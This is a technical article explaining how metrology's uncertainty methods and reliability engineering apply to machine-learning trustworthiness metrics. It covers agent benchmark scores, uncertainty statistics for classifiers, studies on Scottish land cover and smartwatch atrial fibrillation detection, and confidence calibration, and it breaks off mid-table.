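# Measurement Science and Reliability Engineering for Machine-Learning Trustworthiness Metrics

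## What measurement science and reliability engineering mean by reliability

Trustworthiness metrics are numbers that measure how far people can rely on a machine-learning system, such as the share of tasks it completes or the rate at which it breaks a rule. Most of the methods for handling these numbers come from two older disciplines that use the word "reliability" differently. Measurement science, or metrology, deals with how well a reading represents the quantity it is meant to measure, while reliability engineering deals with how long equipment works before it fails.

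Measurement reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated under stated conditions. System reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated period under stated conditions. Suppose an agent, a system built on a language model that plans, calls tools and acts over several steps, completes 80 of 100 customer-service tasks. Measurement reliability concerns whether the test would give 80% again, while system reliability concerns whether the agent will work tomorrow with real customers. A badly designed test can return 80% every time even though the agent fails half its real customers. Scores can also vary from 72% one day to 86% the next when the agent's performance is steady, because each test draws only a few tasks.

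Before the Second World War, people mostly called a test reliable if it gave the same results repeatedly. The US military gave "reliability" its engineering sense in the 1940s, when the vacuum tubes in radar sets and other electronics kept failing and planners needed to know whether equipment would run when expected and for how long.

### The GUM and the VIM

The present rules on measurement uncertainty trace back to 1977, when the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority in metrology, recognised that countries had no common way of expressing uncertainty and asked the International Bureau of Weights and Measures to look into it. The bureau surveyed 32 national laboratories, and 21 had replied by early 1979. Almost all of those 21 wanted an agreed procedure, but they differed on which one. A working group wrote a brief recommendation in 1980, and a later group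 of experts expanded it into a full guide. The current text, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), is the 1995 version of that guide with minor corrections. Metrologists call it the GUM, after its subtitle, *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*.

Its companion is a dictionary, the VIM, available as OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012). The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), founded in 1997, maintains both documents, with a working group for each. The committee's eight member organisations include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). The 2012 vocabulary is the third edition, and JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2023) is a committee draft of the fourth.

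### From a reading to a statement of uncertainty

A measurement starts with its measurand, the quantity someone intends to measure, such as the mass of the flour in a bowl, excluding the bowl. How much detail the definition needs depends on the accuracy wanted. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long, whose temperature and air pressure have to be specified if its length is needed to a micrometre, but not if a millimetre is enough. Whatever the definition leaves open sets a minimum uncertainty that careful work with the instrument cannot reduce. OIML calls this definitional uncertainty. "The agent's success rate" has a lot of it, because the phrase doesn't specify which version of the agent, which tasks, how many attempts at each, or which harness (the software that runs a model through a test).

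Measurement uncertainty describes the spread of the values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand. Metrologists distinguish it from error, which is the difference between the measured value and the value of the measurand, and is usually unknown. A cook with a poor scale may by luck read the mass of the flour almost exactly, but the uncertainty of the reading is still large because the cook cannot know that the reading is accurate. Uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation is called standard uncertainty, written $u$.

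There are two ways to arrive at it. A Type A evaluation is a statistical analysis of repeated observations. JCGM works through twenty thermometer readings with a mean of 100.145 °C and a standard deviation of 1.489 °C. The mean of twenty independent readings is steadier than a single reading by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, so the standard uncertainty of the mean is

$$u = \frac{1.489}{\sqrt{20}} = 0.333\ ^{\circ}\mathrm{C}.$$

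A Type B evaluation uses information other than the statistical analysis of repeated measurements, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification, a handbook or experience. Suppose all we know is that the temperature lies between 96 °C and 104 °C. If every value in that range is equally likely, the standard uncertainty is the half-width divided by $\sqrt{3}$, here $4/\sqrt{3} = 2.3$ °C. If values near the middle are more likely and the distribution is triangular, the standard uncertainty falls to 1.6 °C.

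A Type B evaluation based on well-informed judgement can easily be as good as a Type A evaluation based on a short series of measurements. Ten readings from a normal distribution determine the standard deviation only to within about 24%, and fifty readings to within 10%. JCGM rejects the view that only Type A is scientific and that Type B is guesswork. The two labels refer to how somebody obtained the number and do not match the older division into random and systematic errors. Both kinds combine in the same way afterwards.

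An interval of one standard deviation either side of the estimate is too narrow for many uses, which need an interval that very probably contains the value. Multiplying the standard uncertainty $u$ by a coverage factor $k$ gives the expanded uncertainty, $U = ku$. With a roughly normal distribution and enough data, $k = 2$ gives a level of confidence of about 95% and $k = 3$ about 99%. The temperature above becomes 100.14 ± 0.67 °C with $k = 2$. The report has to state $k$ so that later users can divide $U$ by it to recover $u$.

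The same steps apply to the agent's score. If each completed task counts as 1 and each failure as 0, the hundred results have a standard deviation of about 0.40. Dividing by $\sqrt{100}$ gives a standard uncertainty of 0.04, or four percentage points, so with $k = 2$ the result is 80% ± 8 points. The agent could easily score 75% on a second test with a hundred new tasks from the same pool. This uncertainty covers only the random selection of tasks, and it assumes that they are drawn independently from the pool. It leaves out anything that shifts every result in the same direction, such as a grader who is too lenient.

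### Repeating a measurement and tracing it to a reference

What "the same result when repeated" means depends heavily on which conditions are held fixed. Repeatability is agreement under the narrowest conditions, in which the procedure, operator, measuring system and place stay the same over a short time. Weighing one bag of sugar ten times in five minutes on one kitchen scale tests repeatability. Reproducibility is agreement when the place, operator and measuring system all change, as when friends in other towns weigh the same bag on their own scales. OIML also defines a middle case, intermediate precision, in which the procedure and place stay the same over a longer time but other things, such as the operator, may change. Running an entire agent test twice in one afternoon on one harness tests repeatability. A second laboratory that runs the same tasks with its own harness tests reproducibility,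 and its results may differ even if the first two runs agreed.

Close agreement between repeated measurements also does not make them correct. A kitchen scale whose zero has shifted by 20 g can give readings that agree to within a gram but are all about 20 g off. Averaging more weighings reduces the effect of scatter but does not change the offset. Finding the offset requires weighing an object of known mass, and there must be separate evidence for that mass.

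That support is traceability, a documented, unbroken chain of comparisons that links a result to a reference, with the uncertainty stated at each link. The kitchen scale might link to a shop's test weight, the test weight to a laboratory's mass standard, and the standard to the definition of the kilogram. In an example from JCGM, a certificate gives the mass of a steel one-kilogram standard with an uncertainty of 240 micrograms at three standard deviations, so its standard uncertainty is 80 micrograms. Any measurement that uses the standard includes this uncertainty and adds more, so uncertainty grows with each link from the standard to the kitchen scale. Metrologists call these links calibrations, whereas machine-learning researchers use "calibration" to mean agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

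Traceability makes measurement results comparable. In OIML's example, the distance from the Earth to the Moon and the distance from Paris to London are comparable because both trace back to the metre. A traceable result can still be too uncertain for its purpose.

### Combining uncertainties

Few results come straight off a dial. Most come from a formula $y = f(x_1, \ldots, x_N)$ with several inputs, each with its own standard uncertainty $u(x_i)$. The law of propagation of uncertainty gives the combined standard uncertainty $u_c(y)$:

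$$u_c^2(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 u^2(x_i) + 2\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\sum_{j=i+1}^{N}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,u(x_i)\,u(x_j)\,r(x_i,x_j)$$

Each partial derivative measures how strongly the result responds to a small change in one input. The coefficient $r$ is the correlation between the estimates of two inputs and ranges from −1 to +1. If the inputs are independent, every $r$ is zero and so is the second sum. The law is a first-order approximation, so it needs extra terms where $f$ curves sharply.

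Suppose a cook weighs out 500 g of flour with a standard uncertainty of 4 g and 300 g of sugar with a standard uncertainty of 3 g, and wants the uncertainty of the total. The formula is a plain sum, so both derivatives equal 1. If the cook used two unrelated scales, the estimates are independent and

$$u_c = \sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5\ \mathrm{g}.$$

If the cook used a single scale and all the uncertainty comes from a fault that pushes both readings the same way, then $r = +1$ and

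$$u_c = \sqrt{4^2 + 3^2 + 2 \times 4 \times 3} = 7\ \mathrm{g}.$$

When inputs share a source of error, treating them as independent understates the uncertainty of their sum, and the gap widens with more inputs. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors connected in series, all calibrated against one standard resistor whose standard uncertainty is 0.1 ohm. The total resistance has an uncertainty of 1 ohm, but treating the ten resistors as independent gives 0.32 ohm, which is too small by a factor of about three. The same mistake is possible with the total score on a ten-part test if one grader marked every part, because that grader's habits affect all ten marks.

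For a difference, the correlation reduces the uncertainty instead, because one derivative is now −1 and the correlation term turns negative. On the single faulty scale, the difference between the flour and sugar weights has an uncertainty of only $\sqrt{25 - 24} = 1$ g. This is why a cook can weigh an empty bowl, weigh it again with flour in it, and subtract to get the weight of the flour, even if the scale's zero is off.

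Correlations are hard to estimate, but JCGM offers a way to avoid them. If two inputs are correlated because both depend on corrections from the same thermometer, the analyst can add the thermometer's calibration curve to the formula as a separate input. This makes the shared cause explicit and removes the correlation between the other two inputs.

### Telling a change from noise

Drift is change over time in a system, its inputs or the instrument that measures it. For example, a kitchen scale's spring slackens over the years. Manufacturers often allow for drift in their specifications. JCGM gives the example of a voltmeter with a stated accuracy for use between one and two years after calibration. For a reading of about 0.93 volts, the Type B uncertainty from the specification is 8.7 microvolts. Repeated readings contribute another 12 microvolts, and the combined uncertainty is 15 microvolts.

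Metrologists check for drift by comparing the difference between two results with the uncertainty of that difference. If the difference is smaller than a chosen multiple of its uncertainty, commonly two, the results are compatible. If it is larger, then according to OIML, either somebody made the measurement badly, perhaps by understating its uncertainty, or the quantity itself changed.

Suppose the agent scored 80% last month and scores 70% today, with 100 tasks each time. If each test drew new tasks, the two results are independent, and the standard uncertainties of 4.0 and 4.6 points combine to 6.1. Twice that is 12.2 points, so a drop of ten is consistent with no change. Now suppose both tests used the same 100 tasks. Tasks that were hard for the agent last month are mostly still hard, so the results are correlated, say with $r = 0.6$. The uncertainty of the difference falls to 3.9 points,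 twice that is 7.8, and the same drop now counts as a change. However, the test may have changed rather than the agent, since a new version of the harness can also lower the score, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which happened. Retesting an unchanged agent with a known score can help show whether the test has changed, just as a known weight can be used to check a scale.

### Reliability as survival

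Reliability engineers start from a different quantity, the time $T$ at which a system first fails. The reliability function is the probability that the system is still working at time $t$:

$$R(t) = P(T > t).$$

It starts at 1 for a system that works when switched on, and it can only fall. The failure rate, or hazard, $h(t)$, describes how fast it falls for systems that have lasted so far. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, a system that has survived to time $t$ fails with probability of about $h(t)\,\Delta t$. The two functions carry the same information:

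$$h(t) = -\frac{1}{R(t)}\frac{dR(t)}{dt}, \qquad R(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(s)\,ds\right).$$

If the hazard is a constant $\lambda$, the second formula becomes $R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$. An agent with a constant hazard of 0.02 failures per hour fails once every fifty hours on average. Its chance of running without failure is $e^{-0.16}$, or 85%, over an eight-hour day and $e^{-0.8}$, or 45%, over a forty-hour week.

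Real hazards are seldom constant. For much hardware, the textbook curve starts high while manufacturing faults cause failures, then flattens, then rises as parts wear out, though engineers have disputed how widely it applies. Software has no parts to wear out, but its hazard can still jump, for instance when a supplier replaces the model an agent runs on or a new kind of customer arrives.

A value of $R$ therefore means little without a stated function, period and set of conditions. For the customer-service agent, the function might be to refund the right amount to the right account, in which case a polite reply with the wrong amount is a failure. The period might be one working day or 200 requests. The conditions might be requests in English and a particular version of the payment software. Changing any of these can change $R$, even if the agent stays the same.

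The 80% score lacks these specifications. If $t$ counts tasks instead of hours and the test's tasks are a fair sample of the real ones, the score estimates $R(1)$, the probability of completing a single task without failure. It does not determine $R(50)$, because failures may be spread evenly or arrive in clusters.

When a phenomenon depends on time, JCGM treats the whole set of quantities that describe the dependence as the measurands. $R(t)$ is such a set, so every estimate of system reliability is a measurement result and needs its own uncertainty. That uncertainty is often large. Reliability engineers have long warned that writing an equation for $R(t)$ is far easier than predicting its value for a complex system.

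### The model as instrument and as object

A machine-learning model can be either the instrument in a measurement or the thing being measured. A classifier that labels a satellite image "forest" or "cropland" is an instrument. The property of interest is the land cover, and the classifier's errors contribute to the uncertainty of the result, as a thermometer's do. OIML allows for such instruments because the function that turns inputs into a measured value may be an algorithm. However, its definition of measurement excludes properties without magnitude, such as land-cover classes, and metrologists dispute that exclusion.

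In a model test, the model is the object being measured and the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, is the instrument. "Instrument" here means what OIML calls the measuring system, which includes the harness, the simulated tools, the answer key and the grader. Each of these can change an agent's score even when the agent has not changed. The test can also change the object. A voltmeter that draws too much current lowers the voltage of the battery it is measuring, and an agent whose memory persists between tasks may be slightly different by task 100.

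A shop scale is the object of measurement when an inspector tests it with certified weights to find its error, and the instrument when the shopkeeper weighs cheese. According to JCGM, the inspector can treat the discrepancy as the scale's error only because the uncertainty of the weights is negligible compared with the accuracy required. A benchmark with mistakes in its answer key does not meet this condition, so part of the model's apparent error comes from the key. A classifier's accuracy on labelled images is likewise first a measurement result about the classifier. Someone who later uses the classifier to map a forest can treat that accuracy like a manufacturer's specification and use it in a Type B evaluation of the uncertainty of each new reading.

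Many agent tests use one language model to grade another's work, so "the model is 90% reliable" could describe either the grader or the agent. It could mean that the grader repeats its verdict on 90% of transcripts, which is measurement reliability. It could also mean that the agent has a 90% chance of getting through a week's work without failing, which is system reliability, and the grader's consistency is no evidence of that.

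## Uncertainty of a predicted class

The methods of the GUM are for numbers, but a classifier's result is a category. Metrologists call a property whose values are unordered categories, such as species, blood group or land-cover class, a nominal property. An analyst can code forest, cropland and grassland as 1, 2 and 3, but the codes have no quantitative meaning. If a pixel in a satellite image is equally likely to be forest or grassland, these codes give a standard deviation of 1. Swapping the codes for cropland and grassland gives 0.5, although nothing about the pixel has changed.

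The GUM documents cover one kind of classification, conformity assessment, in which an inspector measures a quantity and compares it with a limit. For example, a laboratory measures the mercury in a water sample and calculates the probability that the sample meets the legal limit. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) explain in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* why this is not enough for machine learning. A classifier learns its rule from data instead of using a limit fixed in advance, and the learning adds uncertainty. Their framework, developed at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, extends the GUM's approach to such classifiers.

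### Measurement or examination

The third edition of the VIM excludes nominal properties from measurement and uses the word "examination" for determining a category. A note on reference materials uses the word and states that the uncertainty of an examination is not a measurement uncertainty. The edition has no entry for examination and does not define its uncertainty.

Chemists and clinical laboratories routinely identify substances and bacteria, and their international bodies, IUPAC and IFCC, wrote their own vocabulary. The vocabulary defines "examination" in the same form as "measurement" and calls the property being examined the "examinand".

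Other metrologists want one word for both activities. Bilson and colleagues cite, for example, some publications from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that use "measurement" for quantities and categories alike, and one from New Zealand's Measurement Standards Laboratory that favours a wider definition. A comment submitted through ISO on a draft of the fourth edition went further and proposed defining a quantity as a property whose instances people can compare by ratio, by order or by equivalence. Categories would then be quantities, and the new chapter on nominal properties would be unnecessary. JCGM rejected this because "nominal quantity" contradicts a century of usage and makes "quantity" a synonym for "property".

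The argument for separate words therefore rests mainly on usage, and the argument against them is that they divide cases oddly. The VIM counts ordered categories as quantities, including pain on a scale from zero to five. A nurse who records a pain score is therefore measuring, even though the difference between two scores has no physical meaning, while a chemist who determines a protein's amino acid sequence is only examining.

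The third edition defined a quantity as a property that has magnitude, which could at least justify the boundary. ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), the draft of the fourth edition, drops the word "magnitude" and defines quantities by the comparisons they allow. Equivalence is also a comparison, so the ISO proposal fits the new definition better than it fit the old one.

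The draft nevertheless distinguishes the two words. In 2018 the working group was preparing two versions, one with minimal changes and one with a wider definition of measurement. The current draft keeps the existing definition and adds a chapter of twenty entries on nominal properties, including examination uncertainty, examination calibration and examination traceability. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the minutes of a January meeting, the committee agreed to put the text to a six-month vote of its member organisations and to leave substantive technical comments for a later edition. The separate vote of ISO and IEC members was due to close on 14 July. BIPM's *JCGM-WG2:VIM* (2026) lists a further working-group meeting for 7 to 11 December.

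Metrologists also disagree about how to define uncertainty. The VIM defines it in terms of dispersion, and some metrologists doubt that unordered categories can be dispersed. The working groups considered defining it instead as the "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". That wording would be easy to apply to categories, since a person can doubt whether a pixel is forest without any notion of distance between forest and cropland. About 450 people answered a poll on the change at a webinar in July 2025. Two-thirds were in favour, but half also wanted more justification. The two working groups could not agree, so the draft keeps the old definition of measurement uncertainty and takes its definition of examination uncertainty from the clinical vocabulary.

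The group responsible for the GUM is at an earlier stage. It held a workshop on artificial intelligence in November 2025 to find out how it could contribute, and JCGM lists uncertainty in classification and examination among the resulting topics. The choice between the terms "measurement" and "examination" does not affect the calculations.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Bilson and colleagues identify five sources of uncertainty in a prediction. One is the training data, because haze distorts the light a satellite records and some labels are wrong. Another is class assignment, which is uncertain when the inputs do not separate the classes. If a hayfield and a young wheat field reflect light in the same way, more training pixels of the same kind will not help distinguish them, but a different input, such as a second image from later in the season, might.

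Two sources of uncertainty come from modelling. Developers choose a type of model, usually by testing several, and another type could have given different probabilities. They then fit the model's parameters to limited data, using a procedure that may settle on one of many locally good solutions. The fifth source is the new input, because the pixel to be labelled has measurement errors, as the training pixels did.

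Machine-learning researchers often divide the sources of uncertainty in a predicted class into two groups. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data and the task. It is called irreducible because a better model or more training samples cannot reduce it, but better inputs, such as data from a better satellite sensor, can reduce part of it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the choice and fitting of the model.

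Methods for evaluating these uncertainties usually assume that new inputs come from the same population as the training data. If they come from a different population, a situation called distribution shift, the calculated uncertainty is no longer dependable and can be very small even for an input unlike anything in the training set.

### Stating the uncertainty of a class

Many classifiers assign a probability to every class before they pick one. For $K$ classes, these probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_K$ sum to 1 and form a probability mass function. Bilson and colleagues treat this function as the full statement of uncertainty for a category, just as a probability density is for a length or a mass.

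They also answer the objection about dispersion by defining a distance between classes, which is 0 if the classes are the same and 1 if they differ. The expected distance from class $k$ is then $1 - p_k$, the probability that the true class is not $k$. This makes dispersion meaningful, but it treats all mistakes as equally large, so confusing broad-leaved with coniferous forest counts as much as confusing forest with a town.

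The most familiar summary of the list is the largest probability, $\hat{p}$, usually called the confidence. A map might record "forest, 0.75". Confidence is the opposite of uncertainty, so researchers who want a single uncertainty figure need a statistic that meets three conditions. It must never be negative. It must be zero only when one class has probability 1, and it must reach its maximum when all classes are equally probable. Dividing by that maximum puts the statistic on a scale from 0 to 1. (The preprint's summary of these conditions accidentally swaps the minimum and the maximum, and the published paper corrects this.)

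Four of the statistics that the paper compares are normalised entropy, Wilcox's variation ratio, the index of qualitative variation and the coefficient of nominal variation:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_K p_k, \qquad u_{\mathrm{WVR}} = 1 - \frac{K\hat{p} - 1}{K - 1},$$

$$u_{\mathrm{IQV}} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2\right), \qquad u_{\mathrm{CNV}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - u_{\mathrm{IQV}}}.$$

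Entropy is the average surprise at learning the true class, where less probable classes are more surprising. Wilcox's ratio is the probability that the top class is wrong, $1 - \hat{p}$, multiplied by $K/(K-1)$. The index of qualitative variation is the rescaled probability that two classes drawn independently from the predicted probabilities differ. The coefficient of nominal variation depends on how far the predicted probabilities are from being equal.

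The paper applies them to three lists of probabilities. A has two classes, while B and C have six each.

| Distribution | Chance that the top class is wrong | Entropy | Wilcox's ratio | Index of qualitative variation | Coefficient of nominal variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| B: 0.5, then five of 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| C: 0.5, 0.46, then four of 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

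B and C have the same top probability, so Wilcox's ratio is the same for both. The other three statistics are lower for C, because two of the six classes share 96% of its probability. C is much more useful to someone who can send a surveyor to check two possibilities, although B looks better at first sight because its top class stands out from the rest.

In the two-class case, Wilcox's ratio and the coefficient of nominal variation are identical. Both give 0.5 for A, which some statisticians consider the natural value for a prediction halfway between certainty and an even split. Entropy gives 0.81. Bilson and colleagues also consider a standard deviation from the mode, which uses both the top probability and the rest of the list. It gives 0.60 for B and 0.56 for C, a gap that seems too small for how much the two lists differ. They do not recommend one statistic for every purpose.

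A has much higher entropy than C, yet A's top class has a 25% chance of being wrong and C's has a 50% chance. A team that sends every prediction with an entropy above 0.6 to a human reviewer would review A and accept C automatically. If the team acts only on the top class, Wilcox's ratio or $1 - \hat{p}$ is a better measure than entropy.

Part of this discrepancy comes from the normalisation. Adding a third class with zero probability to A leaves the prediction unchanged but lowers its normalised entropy from 0.81 to 0.51 and Wilcox's ratio from 0.50 to 0.375. Normalised values are therefore comparable only between classifiers that use the same list of classes, and a report needs to give that list as well as the name of the statistic.

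### From a class to a later quantity

A predicted class is often an input to a further calculation. For instance, a carbon inventory may use one formula for forest and another for grassland. The law of propagation of uncertainty does not work here, because it needs the derivative of the result with respect to each input, and a class does not vary continuously.

Bilson and colleagues solve this by treating the later calculation as $K$ separate formulas, one for each class. If formula $k$ gives a result with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the overall result $z$ has

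$$E[z] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \mu_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[z] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\left(\sigma_k^2 + \mu_k^2\right) - \left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \mu_k\right)^2.$$

Suppose a plot of land is grassland with probability 0.7 and forest with probability 0.3. The carbon estimate is 10 units with a standard deviation of 1 if the plot is grassland, and 20 units with a standard deviation of 2 if it is forest. The mean is $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 20 = 13$. The variance is $0.7 \times (1 + 100) + 0.3 \times (4 + 400) - 169 = 22.9$, so the standard deviation is 4.8. An analyst who kept only the most probable class would report 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and that estimate would be far too low for the three plots in ten that are forest.

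Uncertainty within the two carbon formulas contributes only 1.9 of the total variance of 22.9. The other 21 comes from not knowing which formula applies, so refining the formulas would help very little until the classifier improved.

One weakness of the figure 13 ± 4.8 is that hardly any plot has a value near 13, since the likely values cluster around 10 and 20. An analyst can avoid this by sampling. A computer draws a class from the list of probabilities, then a value from the formula for that class, and repeats this many times to build the whole distribution with its two peaks.

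This is why the full list of probabilities should be passed on, not a summary. Except in simple cases such as two classes, nobody can recover the list from its entropy or Wilcox's ratio. B and C have the same Wilcox's ratio, but C puts 46% of its probability on a single alternative, while B spreads the probability over five alternatives. If the carbon estimate were 20 units for the second class and 10 for all the others, the mean would be 11 for B and 14.6 for C.

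The uncertainty of a total over many plots also depends on whether the plots share errors. With 100 such plots, the expected total is 1,300 units. If the classification errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 48 units. If one patch of haze causes the same error in every plot, it is 479 units. Land-cover classifiers usually treat each pixel separately, so their outputs do not show which figure is closer to the truth. Bilson and colleagues suggest predicting groups of pixels jointly as an extension, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

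### Models that predict a quantity

Regression models, which predict a number instead of a class, fit the existing GUM documents more easily. The trained model replaces the formula $f$, and the analyst propagates the uncertainty of its inputs as usual. Under these documents, the analyst can also treat the fitted parameters as inputs, with their own uncertainties and correlations. Bilson and colleagues conclude that the approach can in principle work for any learned regression model, though the guidance on choosing between models is brief.

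Large neural networks have too many parameters to write out every correlation, so sampling is again more practical. Nested Monte Carlo sampling uses two loops. The outer loop picks one plausible version of the model, for example by retraining it on a random resample of the data. The inner loop draws many possible input values and runs that version on each. The scatter in a version's outputs reflects the uncertainty of the inputs, and the differences between the versions' average outputs reflect the uncertainty of the model.

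Suppose 50 versions of a model each predict the temperature of a furnace for 1,000 input draws. The predictions of a single version have a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the averages of the 50 versions have a standard deviation of 3 °C. The combined standard uncertainty is $\sqrt{2^2 + 3^2} = 3.6$ °C, whereas the usual calculation with one trained model gives 2 °C. Any variation in the furnace temperature that the inputs do not capture has to be added separately.

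This method requires 50 rounds of training and 50,000 predictions. The outer loop also covers only the alternatives included in it. For example, 50 networks trained on readings from the same faulty thermometer will all share its error.

JCGM is preparing a new guide to Monte Carlo propagation and expected that a first committee draft might be ready in the first half of 2026. It is also amending the GUM to remove an inconsistency in the treatment of formulas that are too nonlinear for the first-order law.

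### Land cover in Scotland

Bilson and colleagues tried their framework on a 20 km by 20 km square of Scotland. The inputs for each pixel were its reflectance in ten wavelength bands, which the Sentinel-2 satellite recorded on 1 June 2020 and again on 1 June 2021. The classes were forest, cropland, grassland and settlements.

The labels came from existing maps by the UK Centre for Ecology and Hydrology. The researchers kept only pixels whose class had stayed the same for three earlier years and had a probability above 95% according to the centre's classifier. This left 189,142 pixels, or 4.7% of the area. They trained their model on 10% of the 2020 pixels and tested it on the remaining 90%, then on 90% of the available pixels in the 2021 images.

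The model was a Bayesian version of quadratic discriminant analysis. It assumes that the reflectances within each class follow a ten-dimensional bell curve, and it averages over the plausible shapes of these curves. This explicitly accounts for four of the five sources of uncertainty. For measurement error, the researchers considered only the haze correction, which usually contributes the most. They generated 25 versions of each pixel's reflectances with different amounts of haze. They describe this small number as a proof of concept.

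Bilson and colleagues report that the model misclassified 1.22% of the test pixels in 2020 and 5.72% in 2021. It did worst on settlements, which are rare in the area, so it tends to predict the more common classes. The researchers also scored the model's predictions with normalised cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule that assesses probabilities instead of the chosen class. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than using each class's overall share as its probability for every pixel. The score rose about sevenfold, from 0.0789 to 0.5673, while the error rate rose less than fivefold. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the larger rise indicates that the model gave many of the correct classes very low probabilities in 2021.

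The model's uncertainty also rose, with the average Wilcox's ratio increasing from 0.0081 to 0.0303. With four classes, these values correspond to an average chance of error of 0.6% in 2020 and 2.3% in 2021. If the probabilities were accurate, these averages would match the actual error rates, which were 1.2% and 5.7%. The uncertainty therefore rose with the error rate but was too low in both years, at about half the correct value in 2020 and less than half in 2021.

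For half of the 2020 test pixels, the calculated chance of error was below about one in 29 million. A test on about 170,000 pixels cannot confirm a rate that low, especially when the labels came from another classifier. By 2021 the median calculated chance of error had risen to about one in 18,000.

The 2020 error rate also probably understates the error across the whole area, because pixels that another classifier found easy, and whose class had not changed for years, are likely to be easier to classify than the other 95%. Training and test pixels came from the same image, so a test pixel could have near-identical neighbours in the training set. The 2021 result is a better guide to how the model would perform in later use, but its labels rest on the assumption that land cover changes slowly. A field that a farmer had just converted from grass to crops could therefore count as an error even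 if the model was right. Methods for detecting drift can show that the inputs have changed between two years, but a new ground survey is needed to tell whether the classifier has got worse or the labels are out of date.

### Atrial fibrillation from a wearable sensor

The other study concerned atrial fibrillation, an irregular and often fast heartbeat that increases the risk of stroke and heart failure. Smartwatches and phones can check for it with photoplethysmography, which shines light on the skin and records changes in blood volume. Poor signals make the diagnosis less certain, so a clinician needs to know when to disregard the result.

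Bilson and colleagues took more than 100,000 recordings of 25 seconds each from DeepBeat, a public dataset. The recordings came from 134 patients, with roughly equal numbers showing and not showing atrial fibrillation. The team used data from 110 patients for training and data from the other 24 for testing, so no patient appeared in both sets.

The classifier was a convolutional neural network, which passes a signal through many layers of learned filters. The researchers used Monte Carlo dropout to account for uncertainty in the network's parameters. Monte Carlo dropout runs the recording through the network repeatedly, each time with a different random selection of weights set to zero. The differences between runs indicate how much the prediction depends on particular weights. This takes much less computation than training many networks, but it leaves out uncertainty about the choice of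 model and does not represent input errors explicitly. Methods that do represent input errors required too much computation at this scale.

The network misclassified 20.9% of the test recordings. The average Wilcox's ratio was 0.283, which for two classes corresponds to an average predicted chance of error of 14%. The probabilities were therefore overconfident, as with the land-cover model.

The normalised cross-entropy was 0.874, only slightly better than giving every recording a fifty-fifty probability. A much simpler system that made the same diagnoses, but with 79% confidence in every one, would score better on a balanced test set, at about 0.74. On the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes less, the network's probabilities do slightly better than the simpler system's, at 0.622 against about 0.66. The individual probabilities therefore contain some useful information about which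 diagnoses to doubt, but a minority of very confident errors offsets much of the benefit.

The choice of statistic also affects how uncertain the predictions appear. For the same predictions, the median entropy was 0.218 and the median Wilcox's ratio was 0.070. In both studies, entropy responded most strongly to small differences between confident predictions, while the index of qualitative variation was more sensitive to differences between very uncertain ones.

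The error rate of 20.9% has a large uncertainty because the test included only 24 patients. The test had about 18,000 recordings if each patient contributed an average number. Treating these recordings as independent gives a standard uncertainty of 0.3 percentage points, but recordings from the same patient resemble one another. In the extreme case, where the network is right about all of a patient's recordings or wrong about all of them, the standard uncertainty is 8 percentage points. The actual value lies between these two, and calculating it would require the results for each patient.

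The even split between the classes also limits where these probabilities apply. Far fewer than half of smartwatch users' recordings will show atrial fibrillation. If the true share were 1% and the network were right 79% of the time for both classes, fewer than 4% of its positive results would be correct. A probability learned from balanced data has to be adjusted for the population being tested, and none of the uncertainty statistics shows when this adjustment is missing.

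## Calibration of instruments and of stated confidence

The heart-rhythm classifier in the previous section predicted an average error probability of 14% but misclassified 21% of the recordings. Machine-learning researchers would say that its confidence is poorly calibrated. They use "calibration" both for the agreement between predicted and actual error rates and for the procedures that restore it. Metrologists use the word for comparing an instrument with a standard without adjusting the instrument.

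### The two meanings

The VIM, the metrologists' dictionary, defines calibration as a two-step operation. First, someone uses an instrument to measure standards with known values and uncertainties, and establishes how its readings relate to those values. Then they use this relation to turn later readings into measurement results. Suppose a technician puts certified weights of 200 g, 500 g and 1,000 g on a kitchen scale and reads 220 g, 520 g and 1,020 g. The scale reads 20 g high, so a later reading of 740 g gives a result of 720 g. The uncertainty of that result includes the uncertainty of the weights and the scatter of the readings.

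Resetting a scale's zero is called adjustment, which is separate from calibration, and the scale needs to be recalibrated afterwards. A calibrated scale can therefore read 20 g high, provided its certificate records the offset.

Confidence calibration is a property of a model, not an operation. Let $c$ be the model's stated confidence in an answer, and let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence is calibrated if

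$$P(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that the model states. Of all the answers with a confidence of 0.9, nine in ten should be right. An overconfident model is not calibrated in this sense, even if its developers know exactly how overconfident it is.

The two procedures still have matching parts:

| Calibrating a scale | Checking a model's confidence |
|---|---|
| Certified weights | Test set with known answers |
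| Reading on the dial | Stated confidence |
| Calibration curve, which relates readings to mass | Reliability diagram, which plots the share of right answers against confidence |
| Correction of 20 g | Temperature scaling |

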